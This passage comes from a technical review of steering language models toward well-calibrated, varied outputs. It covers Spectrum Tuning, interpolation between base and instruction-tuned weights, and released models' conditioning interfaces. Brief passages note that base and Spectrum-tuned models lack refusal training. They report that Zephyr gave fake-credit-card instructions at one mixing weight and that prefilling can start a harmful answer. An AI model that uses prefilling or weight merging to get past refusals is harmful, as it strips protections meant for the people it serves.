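The Spectrum-tuned models had a lower multiple-choice loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Their accuracy was higher in 3, lower in 2 and about the same in 10. On free text they did better in 4 of 33 comparisons, worse in 1 and the same in 28. They were better calibrated than the base models in 10 of 15 cases, and better calibrated than both alternatives in 9. On individual answers to the World Values Survey, for example, Gemma's calibration error was 0.006 after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 0.015 for the base model.

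Distributional alignment improved in 10 of 21 comparisons, stayed the same in 10 and worsened in 1. Sorensen and colleagues believe theirs is the first method to improve on base models' distributional alignment on unseen datasets. But about half of the average gain comes from one task, in which the prompt lists the balls in an urn and the model predicts the colour of a random draw. The training data included draws from a deck of cards and several other random processes, so this task was new but fairly similar to some of the training tasks. Without it, the average divergence falls from 0.082 to 0.075.

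The largest gain is in yield, the number of distinct valid outputs, when the prompt contains only a description. Gemma's yield was 40.5 after Spectrum Tuning and 6.2 after instruction tuning. Qwen's was 32.2 and about 5, and Llama's was 37.4 and 24.0. Even when each model used its best temperature, the Spectrum-tuned version had the highest yield in eight of nine combinations of model family and prompt type.

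These outputs were short, such as car models, prime numbers and email addresses. The human evaluation of Gemma mentioned earlier tested longer replies, with four replies to each prompt in two sets of 100 chat prompts. The annotators agreed on roughly three-quarters of their judgments. On prompts from NoveltyBench, the Spectrum-tuned model had a significantly higher yield than both the base model and the instruction-tuned model, and it gave valid replies more often than the base model. On the second set, Infinite-Chats, it did about as well as the base model, and both had a higher yield than the instruction-tuned model. Many of the Infinite-Chats prompts set exact requirements such as "In five words", which the Spectrum-tuned model often failed to meet.

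### What each part of the recipe contributes

Sorensen and colleagues retrained the models, changing one part of the recipe at a time. All figures are averages over the three model families.

| Version | Multiple-choice loss | JS divergence | Yield, description only | Yield, examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.00 | 0.069 | 36.7 | 42.1 |
| Loss on first output only | 1.03 | 0.067 | 37.9 | 33.0 |
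| Loss on last output only | 1.02 | 0.103 | 17.1 | 35.4 |
| Loss on all text | 1.01 | 0.075 | 33.0 | 40.6 |
| 3,900 texts from Spectrum Suite | 1.03 | 0.086 | 21.8 | 35.5 |
| 3,900 texts from capability tests | 1.03 | 0.111 | 12.7 | 21.2 |
| Start from instruction-tuned weights | 1.08 | 0.069 | 33.4 | 42.0 |
| Bracket embeddings for special tokens | 1.43 | 0.063 | 28.0 | 30.0 |
| Random embeddings for special tokens | 1.44 | 0.079 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

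The yields are consistent with the account of what the model learns from each output. Training on first outputs alone worked as well as the full method when the prompt had only a description, but gave a much lower yield when the prompt had only examples. Training on last outputs alone mainly hurt performance when the prompt had no examples. Extending the loss to descriptions and inputs hurt performance slightly.

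Results are less encouraging on multiple-choice loss, the main measure of steerability. This loss fell from 1.19 for the base models to 1.03 after training on capability tests, where most questions have a single right answer. Most of the improvement therefore needs neither varied data nor practice at updating. It may come largely from learning the format and moving probability away from text that is not a valid answer. In the "number game", where people judge whether a number fits a pattern, the base models were right 62% to 70% of the time, but their losses of 0.70 to 0.86 were no better than the 0.69 from giving each answer a 50% probability. They were already well calibrated on this task, so overconfidence is an unlikely cause. Spectrum Tuning lowered the losses to between 0.62 and 0.64.

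The type of data matters more for coverage. Texts from Spectrum Suite gave a much higher yield and a lower divergence than an equal amount of data from capability tests. Quantity matters too, since 3,900 texts from Spectrum Suite left the average divergence slightly above the base models' 0.083.

Starting from instruction-tuned weights worked nearly as well as starting from base weights. The same brief training reduced the instruction-tuned models' divergence from 0.228 to 0.069 and roughly tripled their yield from a description. Instruction tuning had evidently preserved most of what the models needed to produce varied and well-proportioned answers. The published capability tests do not cover these retrained models, so it is unclear how much of their skill as assistants they kept.

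The method also depends on instruction tuning for the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the network) of the special tokens that mark descriptions, inputs and outputs. A base model has no trained embeddings for these tokens, so Sorensen and colleagues copied them from the instruction-tuned version. Using the embedding of an ordinary bracket instead improved distributional alignment but worsened loss and yield, and random embeddings did worst on most measures. The models were trained for only 19 updates, which was probably too few to learn the new tokens well.

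Smaller batches, which give more updates, improved most measures. Reducing the batch from 2,048 texts to 512 raised the yield from a description to 44.8 and lowered the divergence to 0.063. But multiple-choice loss rose by 5%, nearly all of it from Gemma and Llama on one set of opinion questions put to British residents. Sorensen and colleagues conclude that their original models were undertrained.

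### Predicting individual raters

Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, used an early Spectrum-tuned Gemma 3 12B in a competition on modelling disagreement among raters. Entrants had two tasks, to predict how each rater would label items for irony, sarcasm, paraphrase or logical entailment, and to predict how labels would be distributed across raters. Sorensen and Choi fine-tuned the model further on the competition's own data, then filled each prompt with the rater's earlier labels. Their system won both tasks overall.

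Spectrum Tuning contributed only part of this. Removing it raised the error rate on irony from 28.9% to 30.3%, a significant difference, but had no significant effect on the other three datasets. Two of those had only 50 test items, too few to detect a small effect. The third, on sarcasm, had 704, and its average error barely changed, from 0.156 to 0.157. Reducing the prompt to a single earlier label worsened results on all four datasets.

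In the competition, more than doubling the model's size helped at least as much as Spectrum Tuning on the irony and sarcasm datasets. Without the further fine-tuning, the Spectrum-tuned 12B model had an error rate of 31.6% on irony, about the same as the 31.2% of an untuned 27B base model. On sarcasm, the larger base model did better, at 0.176 compared with 0.191. Sorensen and Choi did not report results for a Spectrum-tuned 27B model, so it is unclear whether the two gains add up. Because Sorensen led both projects, the competition is not an independent replication.

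### Related ways of fitting distributions

Centaur, a model of human behaviour by Binz and colleagues (2024), also restricts the loss to the tokens of interest. According to Sorensen and colleagues, it differs mainly in its data, which comes from cognitive science experiments. This data is suited to predicting how participants behave in similar experiments. Spectrum Suite also includes poems, synthetic text and random draws, so its training covers sources that have no human respondent.

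In an earlier and simpler approach, Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on samples from diffuse distributions, which have many acceptable outputs, such as the random countries above. They found that this helped prevent mode collapse. Spectrum Tuning includes 270 texts from that project, but it uses far more data and adds examples in the context, so a model is also trained to infer which distribution to match.

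A developer who already knows the target probabilities does not need samples. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a KL loss to set the probabilities of special steering tokens, which resemble GDPO's belief tokens, and a preference loss to make each response match its token. The paper reports better control than prompting or DPO on six datasets. However, its method requires a stated target, while Spectrum Tuning can learn from samples alone.

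### Long texts

A model can fit each token closely and still produce poor long samples. *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* (2026), by the pseudonymous developer Rosmine, used ordinary SFT to train Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 185,000 web texts. At a temperature of 1, where a perfectly fitted model would reproduce the training distribution, 36% of the outputs contained non-English characters, versus 0.1% of the human texts. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 cut this to 1%, but 53% of the outputs then had three consecutive sentences starting with the same word, versus 17% of the human texts.

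Very small errors could produce the first result. One stray token in 2,200 would spoil about 36% of 1,000-token texts, yet giving stray tokens that much probability raises the loss by only about 0.0005 nats per token. A low loss is therefore weak evidence about the quality of long samples. These runs started from instruction-tuned models, so some of the faults may come from earlier post-training.

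Rosmine proposes a different algorithm, Distribution Fine Tuning, and reports results for a 14B model trained with it. A language-model judge preferred the model's text to human text 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for the best SFT setting. A perfect match to human text would give 50%. Rosmine keeps the algorithm proprietary and offers it through a beta training service, so outsiders cannot test what causes the improvement.

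### The cost in helpfulness

Spectrum Tuning leaves a model's general ability close to the base version's and well below the instruction-tuned version's. Each cell below gives percentages for the Spectrum-tuned, base and instruction-tuned versions, in that order. AlpacaEval 2 measures chat quality, and IFEval measures whether replies follow exact instructions. The other tests cover knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

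| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 5.9 / 6.9 / 53.8 | 30.4 / 33.5 / 63.1 | 3.6 / 3.6 / 24.6 |
| IFEval | 40.7 / 43.6 / 80.6 | 71.2 / 72.6 / 87.1 | 37.7 / 29.6 / 79.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8 / 44.8 / 59.2 | 58.4 / 55.5 / 68.4 | 35.8 / 36.0 / 48.1 |
| GPQA | 25.7 / 25.0 / 37.7 | 33.9 / 38.6 / 41.1 | 24.6 / 20.8 / 31.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 73.8 / 72.7 / 82.1 | 78.6 / 78.9 / 77.0 | 64.1 / 63.1 / 72.2 |
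| TruthfulQA | 51.6 / 48.3 / 61.0 | 49.8 / 52.9 / 55.3 | 43.5 / 44.6 / 55.1 |

The instruction-tuned version scored higher than the Spectrum-tuned one in 17 of 18 comparisons. Sorensen writes in his dissertation that Spectrum Tuning improves instruction-following. It did for short descriptions, where the share of valid outputs rose from under 20% to over 60%. But on IFEval's more exact instructions, only Llama improved, while Gemma and Qwen lost 1 to 3 points.

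Spectrum-tuned models are also not trained to refuse harmful requests, and they try to match any description they receive. Base models have the same weakness, but Spectrum-tuned models follow descriptions more reliably, so a developer with a more dangerous base model would need to add safeguards.

Sorensen and colleagues did not train any model for both chat and distribution fitting. They suggest that the two goals may conflict so much that developers need separate models, and point to BARE, which generates synthetic data by having a base model write drafts and an instruction-tuned model refine them. The version that started from instruction-tuned weights gives some reason to hope that a single model could do both. Running the capability tests on it would show how much helpfulness it lost in those few updates.

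## Interpolating between base and fine-tuned weights

Spectrum Tuning requires further training, whereas weight interpolation combines two models that already exist, usually a base model and its instruction-tuned version, by averaging their parameters. If $\theta$ stands for all of a model's parameters, the new model is

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

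Equivalently, the new model's weights are the base weights plus a fraction $\alpha$ of the change that fine-tuning made, which researchers call the task vector. Interpolation moves a model part of the way back to its starting point after training, whereas a KL penalty holds it near that point during training. In this section, $\alpha$ is the share given to the more heavily trained model, although some papers use other letters or define $\alpha$ as the other model's share.

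### When averaging works

A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so the average of two good networks can be a bad one. In simple cases, though, the average can behave like a compromise between the two. Suppose a tiny model chooses between answers A and B, and the log-odds of A are the product of two weights. In the base model both weights are 1, so the log-odds are 1 and A has a probability of 73%. Fine-tuning raises both weights to 2, so the log-odds rise to 4 and the probability to 98%. Averaging the two models makes both weights 1.5, which gives log-odds of 2.25 and a probability of 90%.

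Suppose someone trains another model from scratch and both weights end up at −2. Their product is also 4, so this model behaves exactly like the fine-tuned one. But averaging it with the base model gives two weights of −0.5, and A's probability falls to 56%, lower than in either model.

Large networks have very many of these equivalent settings, and separately trained networks usually reach different ones. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) explains that averaging all the layers of two networks typically gives no better accuracy than random weights. Networks that share part of their training are an exception. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's settings and usually changes them only a little, and accuracy often stays high along the straight line between the two models. This property, called linear mode connectivity, has been observed in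 experiments but is not guaranteed in general, and long or aggressive fine-tuning could move a model too far for it to hold.

### Averaging weights, log-odds or probabilities

A user can also run both models and mix their outputs. For the tiny model and its fine-tuned version, an equal mixture gives three different results:

| Averaged quantity | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | 86% |
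| Log-odds | 92% |
| Weights | 90% |

Averaging weights approximates averaging log-odds when fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. For example, suppose a model's log-odds are the product of two weights, and fine-tuning raises both from 1 to 1.1. Averaging the weights gives log-odds of 1.1025, and averaging the log-odds gives 1.105. The two methods give identical results if fine-tuning changes only a network's final linear layer.

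Averaging log-probabilities gives a geometric mixture, which favours answers that both models consider likely. Suppose the base model gives A 30%, B 20% and invalid text 50%, while the tuned model gives them 98.9%, 1% and 0.1%. Averaging the probabilities leaves 25% on invalid text and about 10% on B. The geometric mixture leaves 4% on invalid text, but it also reduces B to 7%.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show that the geometric mixture has a precise meaning for a model at the RLHF optimum. If $\pi_\beta$ is the optimum for a penalty of strength $\beta$, then

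$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

Giving the trained model a weight of $\lambda$ therefore has the same effect as retraining with a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$. In the earlier three-answer example, the optimum was 42%, 58% and 0.05% at $\beta=0.1$. Mixing this optimum with the reference model at $\lambda=0.1$ gives 60%, 33% and 6%, which is the optimum at $\beta=1$.

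The equation is exact for whole responses. Liu and colleagues mix the models one token at a time, which is an approximation, but they found that the result behaved much like a retrained model. In their example, they asked Zephyr-7b, a small chat model, for help making a fake credit card. At $\lambda=0$ the model gave instructions. At $\lambda=1/6$ it condemned the crime but still offered a general overview, at $\lambda=1$ it advised against the crime, and at $\lambda=10$ it began to lose coherence.

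Decoding-time realignment runs both models for every token, which doubles the time and memory needed. Liu and colleagues found that averaging the weights avoids this overhead but performs worse. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) proposes training a single model to imitate the mixture of the two models' outputs.

How well a geometric mixture responds to context depends on whether the tuned model still responds to it. Suppose an example in the prompt triples the base model's odds between two answers. If the tuned model ignores the example, an equal mixture multiplies the odds by only about 1.7, the square root of three. If the tuned model's odds also triple, but a large difference in reward has made them extreme, the mixture keeps the full threefold shift and halves the reward's effect on the log odds. Interpolated weights should behave similarly when the change from fine-tuning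 is small.

### Origins in image classification

Wortsman and colleagues developed the method for CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by choosing the caption that fits it best. Fine-tuning its final layer on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, raised accuracy on ImageNet from 76.2% to 85.4%. But average accuracy fell from 73.3% to 71.8% on five related datasets, which included sketches and unusual photographs.

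"Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models" introduces WiSE-FT, which fine-tunes a model and then averages the new weights with the original ones. Compared with earlier methods, it improved accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points on five related datasets and by 1.6 points on ImageNet. An averaged model could therefore be more accurate than both the original and the fine-tuned model. The paper recommends $\alpha=0.5$, an equal average, when nothing is known about the task, because it was close to the best value in a range of experiments. These results measure only whether the top answer was correct, so they don't show whether the averaged models' probabilities were accurate.

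### Forgetting after RLHF

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) applied interpolation to language models in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. The alignment tax is the loss of other abilities caused by alignment training. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on chat data, then trained it further by repeatedly sampling several responses and fine-tuning on the one with the highest reward. As reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse, while commonsense question-answering improved at first and then declined.

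Lin and colleagues then averaged the weights from before and after the reward training, with the mixing weight $\alpha$ ranging from 0 to 1. Giving more weight to the starting model recovered lost abilities but lowered the reward. At most levels of reward, averaging preserved more ability than early stopping, penalties on weight changes, low-rank training and distillation from the starting model. It also did better on two of three benchmarks than rehearsal on pretraining text, even with four times as much of that text as reward-training data. They suggest that the rehearsal text, about 0.01% of the pretraining data, was too small a sample.

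Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, used weight averaging at three stages of reinforcement learning on Gemma 7B:

1. During training, the KL penalty anchors the model to a running average of its own weights instead of to the SFT model.
2. Two or more separately trained models are merged into one, which earns a higher reward than any of them.
3. The merged model is averaged with its starting point, usually with $\alpha=0.3$, and the result becomes the starting point for another round.

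In the third stage, they tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. As $\alpha$ decreased, KL divergence from the SFT model fell proportionally faster than reward. This is expected for small changes, because KL divergence grows with $\alpha^2$ and the gain in reward grows with $\alpha$, so halving $\alpha$ removes three-quarters of the divergence but only half of the gain. The averaged models also earned more reward at a given divergence than any checkpoint from the training runs, so averaging did better than stopping early. Reward was highest at $\alpha = 1$ and divergence was lowest at $\alpha = 0$, so no value in between was best on both measures.

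In human or automated comparisons with Mixtral, a larger open model, the model from a single run scored 0.07 on a scale where zero means no preference. WARP scored 0.13 after one round and 0.18 after three, then stopped improving. Each round requires several reinforcement learning runs, so WARP takes much more compute than a single merge.

Both studies average the weights back towards a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the averaging can undo changes from reward training but not the narrowing that came before it.

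### Early and late checkpoints

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, used weight averaging to recover pass@k. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on worked mathematics solutions for ten passes over the data. Single-attempt accuracy kept rising, but pass@k for larger $k$ peaked early and then fell because the models increasingly repeated one line of reasoning for each problem.

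They averaged the last checkpoint with one from the end of the first training pass. At some values of $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.9, the result had higher single-attempt accuracy than the last checkpoint and higher pass@k than the early one. An equal average worked reasonably well on all their datasets. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it raised the accuracy of answers chosen from many samples by 5 to 7%. It was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning than either the last checkpoint or an early one with a high pass@4.

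Dang and colleagues explain the gain with a formula that is exact for two attempts. If $e$ is the model's error rate on a problem, then

$$\text{average pass@2}=1-\bigl(\text{mean}(e)^2+\text{variance}(e)\bigr)$$

A model can improve by making fewer errors on average or by spreading its errors more evenly across problems. Fine-tuning lowered the mean error rate but raised its variance across problems, because the model came to solve some problems almost always and others almost never. Raising the sampling temperature lowered the variance but raised the mean. Averaging the weights lowered both. Raising the temperature alone never reached the averaged model's pass@k.

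Overfitting during the ten passes may have caused much of this collapse. In a further test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned for five passes on a broad set of reasoning problems. Pass@k grew more slowly but did not fall, and averaging the weights from the third and fifth passes still improved both measures. The early checkpoints in all these experiments were already fine-tuned, so the results don't show what happens when a fine-tuned model is averaged with its base.

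### Calibration and instruction-following

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) averages the weights of base models with those of their released instruction-tuned versions. It tests Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with up to 27 billion parameters, with $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9. In the table, accuracy and calibration error are measured on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, the MATH score covers only the hardest problems, and a higher ToxiGen score means less toxic output.

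| | $\alpha$ | Accuracy | Calibration error | IFEval | MATH | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0 | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2 |
| | 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 43.3 |
| | 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2 |
| | 1 | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 43.6% | 0.063 | 29.4% | 22.6% | 60.3 |
| | 0.5 | 45.5% | 0.148 | 51.4% | 28.7% | 58.5 |
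| | 0.9 | 45.0% | 0.277 | 56.8% | 35.8% | 58.1 |
| | 1 | 43.1% | 0.451 | 71.4% | 49.0% | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 32.7% | 0.059 | 7.8% | 5.9% | – |
| | 0.5 | 36.5% | 0.049 | 23.7% | 11.5% | – |
| | 0.9 | 37.7% | 0.064 | 39.2% | 15.3% | – |
| | 1 | 37.7% | 0.191 | 73.0% | 19.9% | – |

For Gemma and Qwen, an intermediate mixture of the weights was more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either the base or the instruction-tuned model. Temperature scaling cannot improve accuracy, because it leaves the most likely answer unchanged. Interpolation only partly restored calibration. At $\alpha=0.5$, Gemma's calibration error was half the instruction-tuned model's but eleven times the base model's. The instruction-tuned models followed instructions best or nearly best, and an equal mixture scored 20 to 49 points lower on IFEval.

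With Llama, by contrast, adding just 10% of the base model brought calibration error almost back to the base level with no loss of accuracy, but nearly halved the IFEval score.

Some of the sharpest changes may be artifacts of how the models were tested. Gemma's calibration error rises by about 0.04 with each step of 0.1 up to $\alpha=0.9$, then by 0.10 in the step to 1 and by only 0.015 in the step to 1.1. Qwen's ToxiGen score stays near 58 and then jumps to 83 in the last step. The prompt format may have differed, for example if a chat template was used for the instruction-tuned model but not for the merges. If so, the gain in calibration and the losses in instruction-following and safety at $\alpha=0.9$ are smaller than the table shows. Accuracy changes more smoothly, so the finding that a middle point can be the most accurate is more secure.

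Hu and colleagues state that no merged model is less safe than the base model, since anyone can already download the base model. But in their results, the Qwen merges scored 1 to 2.5 points lower than the base model on ToxiGen and up to 1.7 points higher on a test of hazardous knowledge. These differences are small, though the drop in safety from the instruction-tuned model is large enough that a developer would have to test any merge before releasing it.

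Two further tests are more relevant to prediction. On SimBench, the benchmark of group responses, the best merge scored 20.4 out of 100, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the instruction-tuned one, so it was still a poor predictor of human answers. On open-ended prompts from NoveltyBench, Gemma 12B merges offered better combinations of quality and variety than a linear trade-off between the base and instruction-tuned models would give.

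### Choosing α by layer or task

The best $\alpha$ depends on the model and the task. On MMLU-Pro it was 0.4 for Gemma 12B and 0.9 for Qwen2.5 3B. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it was 0.7 for Gemma 27B and 0.2 for Gemma 12B, though differences there were often too small to be meaningful. Hu and colleagues chose the best value using the same questions on which they reported the result, which slightly favours the merges. They found that 0.5 was a reasonable default. Values above 1, which exaggerate the effect of fine-tuning, were harmful. At $\alpha=2$, Gemma 12B's IFEval score fell to 10%.

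A developer can also choose a separate $\alpha$ for each group of layers. Lin and colleagues found that averaging only the lower layers improved both reward and performance on other tasks, perhaps because different tasks use similar low-level representations of words. Their method, heterogeneous model averaging, divides the network into a few parts and searches for the ratios that give the highest reward without increasing the alignment tax. They report that it gave a consistently better trade-off than a single $\alpha$ on OpenLLaMA-3B and Mistral-7B. They also found that tuning the ratios for one task did not prevent forgetting on others, so a developer who wants a general predictor would need to tune them on many sources of data.

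The shape of the path between the two models seems to matter less. Hu and colleagues mainly used spherical interpolation, which follows an arc instead of a straight line. Ramé and colleagues observed that the full weights of related models point in almost the same direction, so the arc and the line nearly coincide. At $\alpha=0.5$, Gemma 12B's accuracy was 44.07% on the arc and 44.04% on the line. IFEval scores were less consistent. On the line, Qwen2.5 7B scored 50% at $\alpha=0.5$, 33% at 0.6 and 57% at 0.9, which is another reason to doubt individual IFEval scores.

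### Testing steerability along the path

None of these studies reports in-context steerability as a main result. SimBench comes closest, because some of its questions describe the group whose answers the model must predict, but it does not test whether a model learns from examples. Better calibration on MMLU-Pro is weak evidence of steerability, since the right answers to its questions do not depend on who is responding.

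Spectrum Suite could be used to test directly whether averaging base and fine-tuned weights restores a model's response to context. Sorensen and colleagues have already measured the base and instruction-tuned models for three model families. An experimenter could create nine merges of each pair, keep the prompt format fixed, and plot loss on a new example against the number of examples in the prompt. Calibration error, JS divergence, yield and IFEval would show what each merge gained and lost. The experiment should include the instruction-tuned model at its best temperature as a control. If the control matched the merges, averaging would only have softened the model's probabilities without restoring its response to context.

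A second test would be to average Dierking and colleagues' collapsed Llama models with the original model. If this restored steerability while the default stayed on the trained side, a developer could get much of the benefit of recognition tuning without more training. Averaging a Spectrum-tuned model with an instruction-tuned one would also be worth trying, since both start from the same base and together they have the strengths that the base model and the assistant each lack.

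### Access to both sets of weights

Merging takes little computation and does not need a GPU, so these experiments would require little beyond the evaluations. But outsiders need both sets of weights, from models with the same architecture and a shared training history. They cannot merge a model that is available only through an API, or one whose developer released the assistant but kept the base private. Decoding-time realignment does not avoid this problem, because it needs token probabilities from both models. The developers of closed models have both checkpoints and could offer users a choice of $\alpha$. It is uncertain whether a useful middle point exists for their largest models, because the studies described here stop at 27 billion parameters, and heavier post-training may move a model further from its base.

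## Released models that can still be conditioned

As of late November 2026, someone who wants to use a language model as a predictor can choose from open base models, research checkpoints trained to fit distributions or imitate people, assistants with a few trained settings, and closed assistants that users steer only through the prompt. The interface also matters. If it returns token probabilities, a user can read a forecast directly instead of estimating it from many samples. If it allows prefilling, the user can write the start of an answer for the model to continue, much as one prompts a base model.

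| | User can condition on | Token probabilities | Prefilled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open base models | Any text | Yes | Yes |
| Spectrum-tuned models | Description and examples | Yes | Yes |
| NVIDIA's SteerLM model | Messages and attribute scores | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Messages and reasoning effort | No | Not stated |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 | Messages and reasoning effort | Not stated | Can return an error |

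"Not stated" means the feature does not appear in the developer's change log or release notes. The first three rows are marked "yes" because users can run those models themselves.

### Open base models

Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 all have base versions that anyone can download, and most of the experiments described so far used models from these families. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their knowledge and reasoning are well behind those of current assistants. Developers who release an assistant's weights don't always release its base model, so users have to check whether each newer family includes one.

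Base models have nearly disappeared from OpenAI's public interface. In January 2024, OpenAI replaced its GPT-3 base models with two others, babbage-002 and davinci-002. At the time of the announcement, it had no plans to release new models through the interface that served them. A third-party list, *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for both. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* includes fine-tuned versions of the two models, which makes that date plausible but doesn't confirm it.

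A base model hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, which may be one reason companies keep theirs private. Sorensen and colleagues leave open whether a company could offer a highly steerable model with well-matched distributions and still maintain its safety constraints.

### Research checkpoints

Sorensen and colleagues released their Spectrum-tuned models, and at least one company, Featherless, hosts the Llama version. Its page for the model, *tsor13/spectrum-Llama-3.1-8B-v1* (2025), recommends sampling at a temperature of 1 without discarding unlikely tokens, because the model is meant to reproduce a distribution directly. Users can supply a description, examples or both. The model accepts about 32,000 tokens, but the texts used in Spectrum Tuning were at most 1,024 tokens long, so its calibration on much longer prompts is uncertain.

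Other checkpoints simulate people. Centaur predicts the choices of participants in psychology experiments. Microsoft's UserLM-8b, released in 2025, plays the human side of a conversation with an assistant. Its developers trained a Llama 3 base model to predict the users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. Given a goal for the simulated user, it writes an opening message and follow-ups, and determines when the conversation ends. This is useful for testing assistants, but realistic messages don't show that the model simulates each kind of user as often as that kind occurs in reality.

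### Assistants with an effort setting

SteerLM's attribute scores change the kind of answer a user gets, whereas the setting now common in commercial assistants controls how much the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI offers levels from "none" upwards, though not every model supports all of them. Anthropic is testing a way to change the effort level between messages on some Claude models. More effort may make a forecast more accurate, but the setting doesn't let a user specify a population or ask for a wider spread of answers.

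Other controls have become less common. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not return token probabilities, accept a custom temperature, or let users turn off its reasoning. The entry for GPT-6.2, released in November, does not specify whether these limits still apply. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users report an error message that reasoning models do not support token probabilities, although GPT-5.1 did return some.

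Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Its older guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended prefilling to fix the format of an answer or keep Claude in character. The software company Agno notes in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefilling. The Claude Haiku 5.5 entry in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* warns that prefilling or setting a temperature can return an error. Reasoning before an answer is always turned on in Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, but users can turn it off in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic may have restricted prefilling partly for safety, since a user could write the first line of a harmful answer and let the model continue.

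Token probabilities would be less informative for a reasoning model anyway. Suppose a model's reasoning leads it to "very" in 60% of attempts and to "rather" in 40%, and it is nearly certain of its answer by the time it finishes reasoning. After any one attempt, the answer it had reached would have a token probability of about 99%, so recovering the 60/40 split requires repeated sampling. At GPT-6.1 Sol's standard price of $10 per million output tokens, 1,000 samples of 500 tokens each would cost about $5 for one question, or $50,000 for a benchmark of 10,000 questions. That many samples would estimate a 30% share to within about 3 percentage points.

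### Closed assistants steered by prompt

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have no effort setting, so users steer them with a system prompt, messages and examples. They have been among the easier closed models to study because they return token probabilities and accept a custom temperature. On 6 January 2027, OpenAI will stop its remaining self-service customers from starting new fine-tuning jobs, and on 14 January it will shut both models down. After that, outsiders will need special access to repeat experiments like those of Tan and colleagues on GPT-4.1 or Dierking and colleagues on GPT-4.1 mini.

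Users can still give newer closed models a lot of context. Claude Opus 5.5 accepts a million tokens, enough for thousands of survey answers and about a thousand times as much as Sorensen and colleagues used in their steerability tests. A long context gives the model more evidence, but the model may still revise its probabilities by the wrong amount.

### Drafting with one model and refining with another

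Another approach uses a base model for variety and an instruction-tuned model for quality. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa et al., 2025) generates training data this way. The base model drafts each item from a prompt with three examples. The instruction-tuned model then corrects and improves each draft separately, with instructions to keep its concept.

They used this method to write 1,000 school math problems with solutions, then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on them. The table shows the small model's accuracy on 500 GSM8K problems. The model scored 21.8% without this training.

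| Draft | Refined by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B Instruct | – | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o | – | 22.4% |
| Llama 70B base | – | 22.4% |
| Llama 70B Instruct | Llama 70B Instruct | 25.4% |
| Llama 70B base | Llama 70B Instruct | 29.8% |
| Llama 70B base | GPT-4o | 35.8% |

The paper also gives 32.8% for the fifth row. Its headline improvement of 101% compares the last row with the first, so it partly reflects a stronger refiner. The improvement over data from GPT-4o alone is 60%. Refinement accounts for at least half of the gain in the all-Llama version, since refining the instruction-tuned model's own drafts raises accuracy by 7.6 points. Using base drafts adds 4.4 points, or 5.0 with GPT-4o as the refiner. With 500 test problems, either of these two differences alone could be noise, but both are in the same direction.

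Refinement hardly changed how similar the problems were to one another, so the refined problems kept most of the base model's variety. But on a programming task, the base model often copied phrases from its three examples, and its outputs were more alike than the instruction-tuned model's. On that task and on one question-answering dataset, data from Llama 70B Instruct alone worked better than data from the all-Llama version of BARE.

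Changing the prompt can close much of the gap in variety between an assistant and a base model. When Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for several emails in one reply, the average similarity between emails fell from 0.574 to 0.363, close to the base model's 0.350. BARE, with an 8-billion-parameter base model and GPT-4o as refiner, still produced better training data than every prompting method they tested on GPT-4o alone.

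BARE's weakness for prediction is that the refiner's edits change the distribution in ways nobody has specified. If the refiner makes the base model's blunt survey answers more balanced, the answers may still be varied but no longer match those of the respondents.

### Switching models between words

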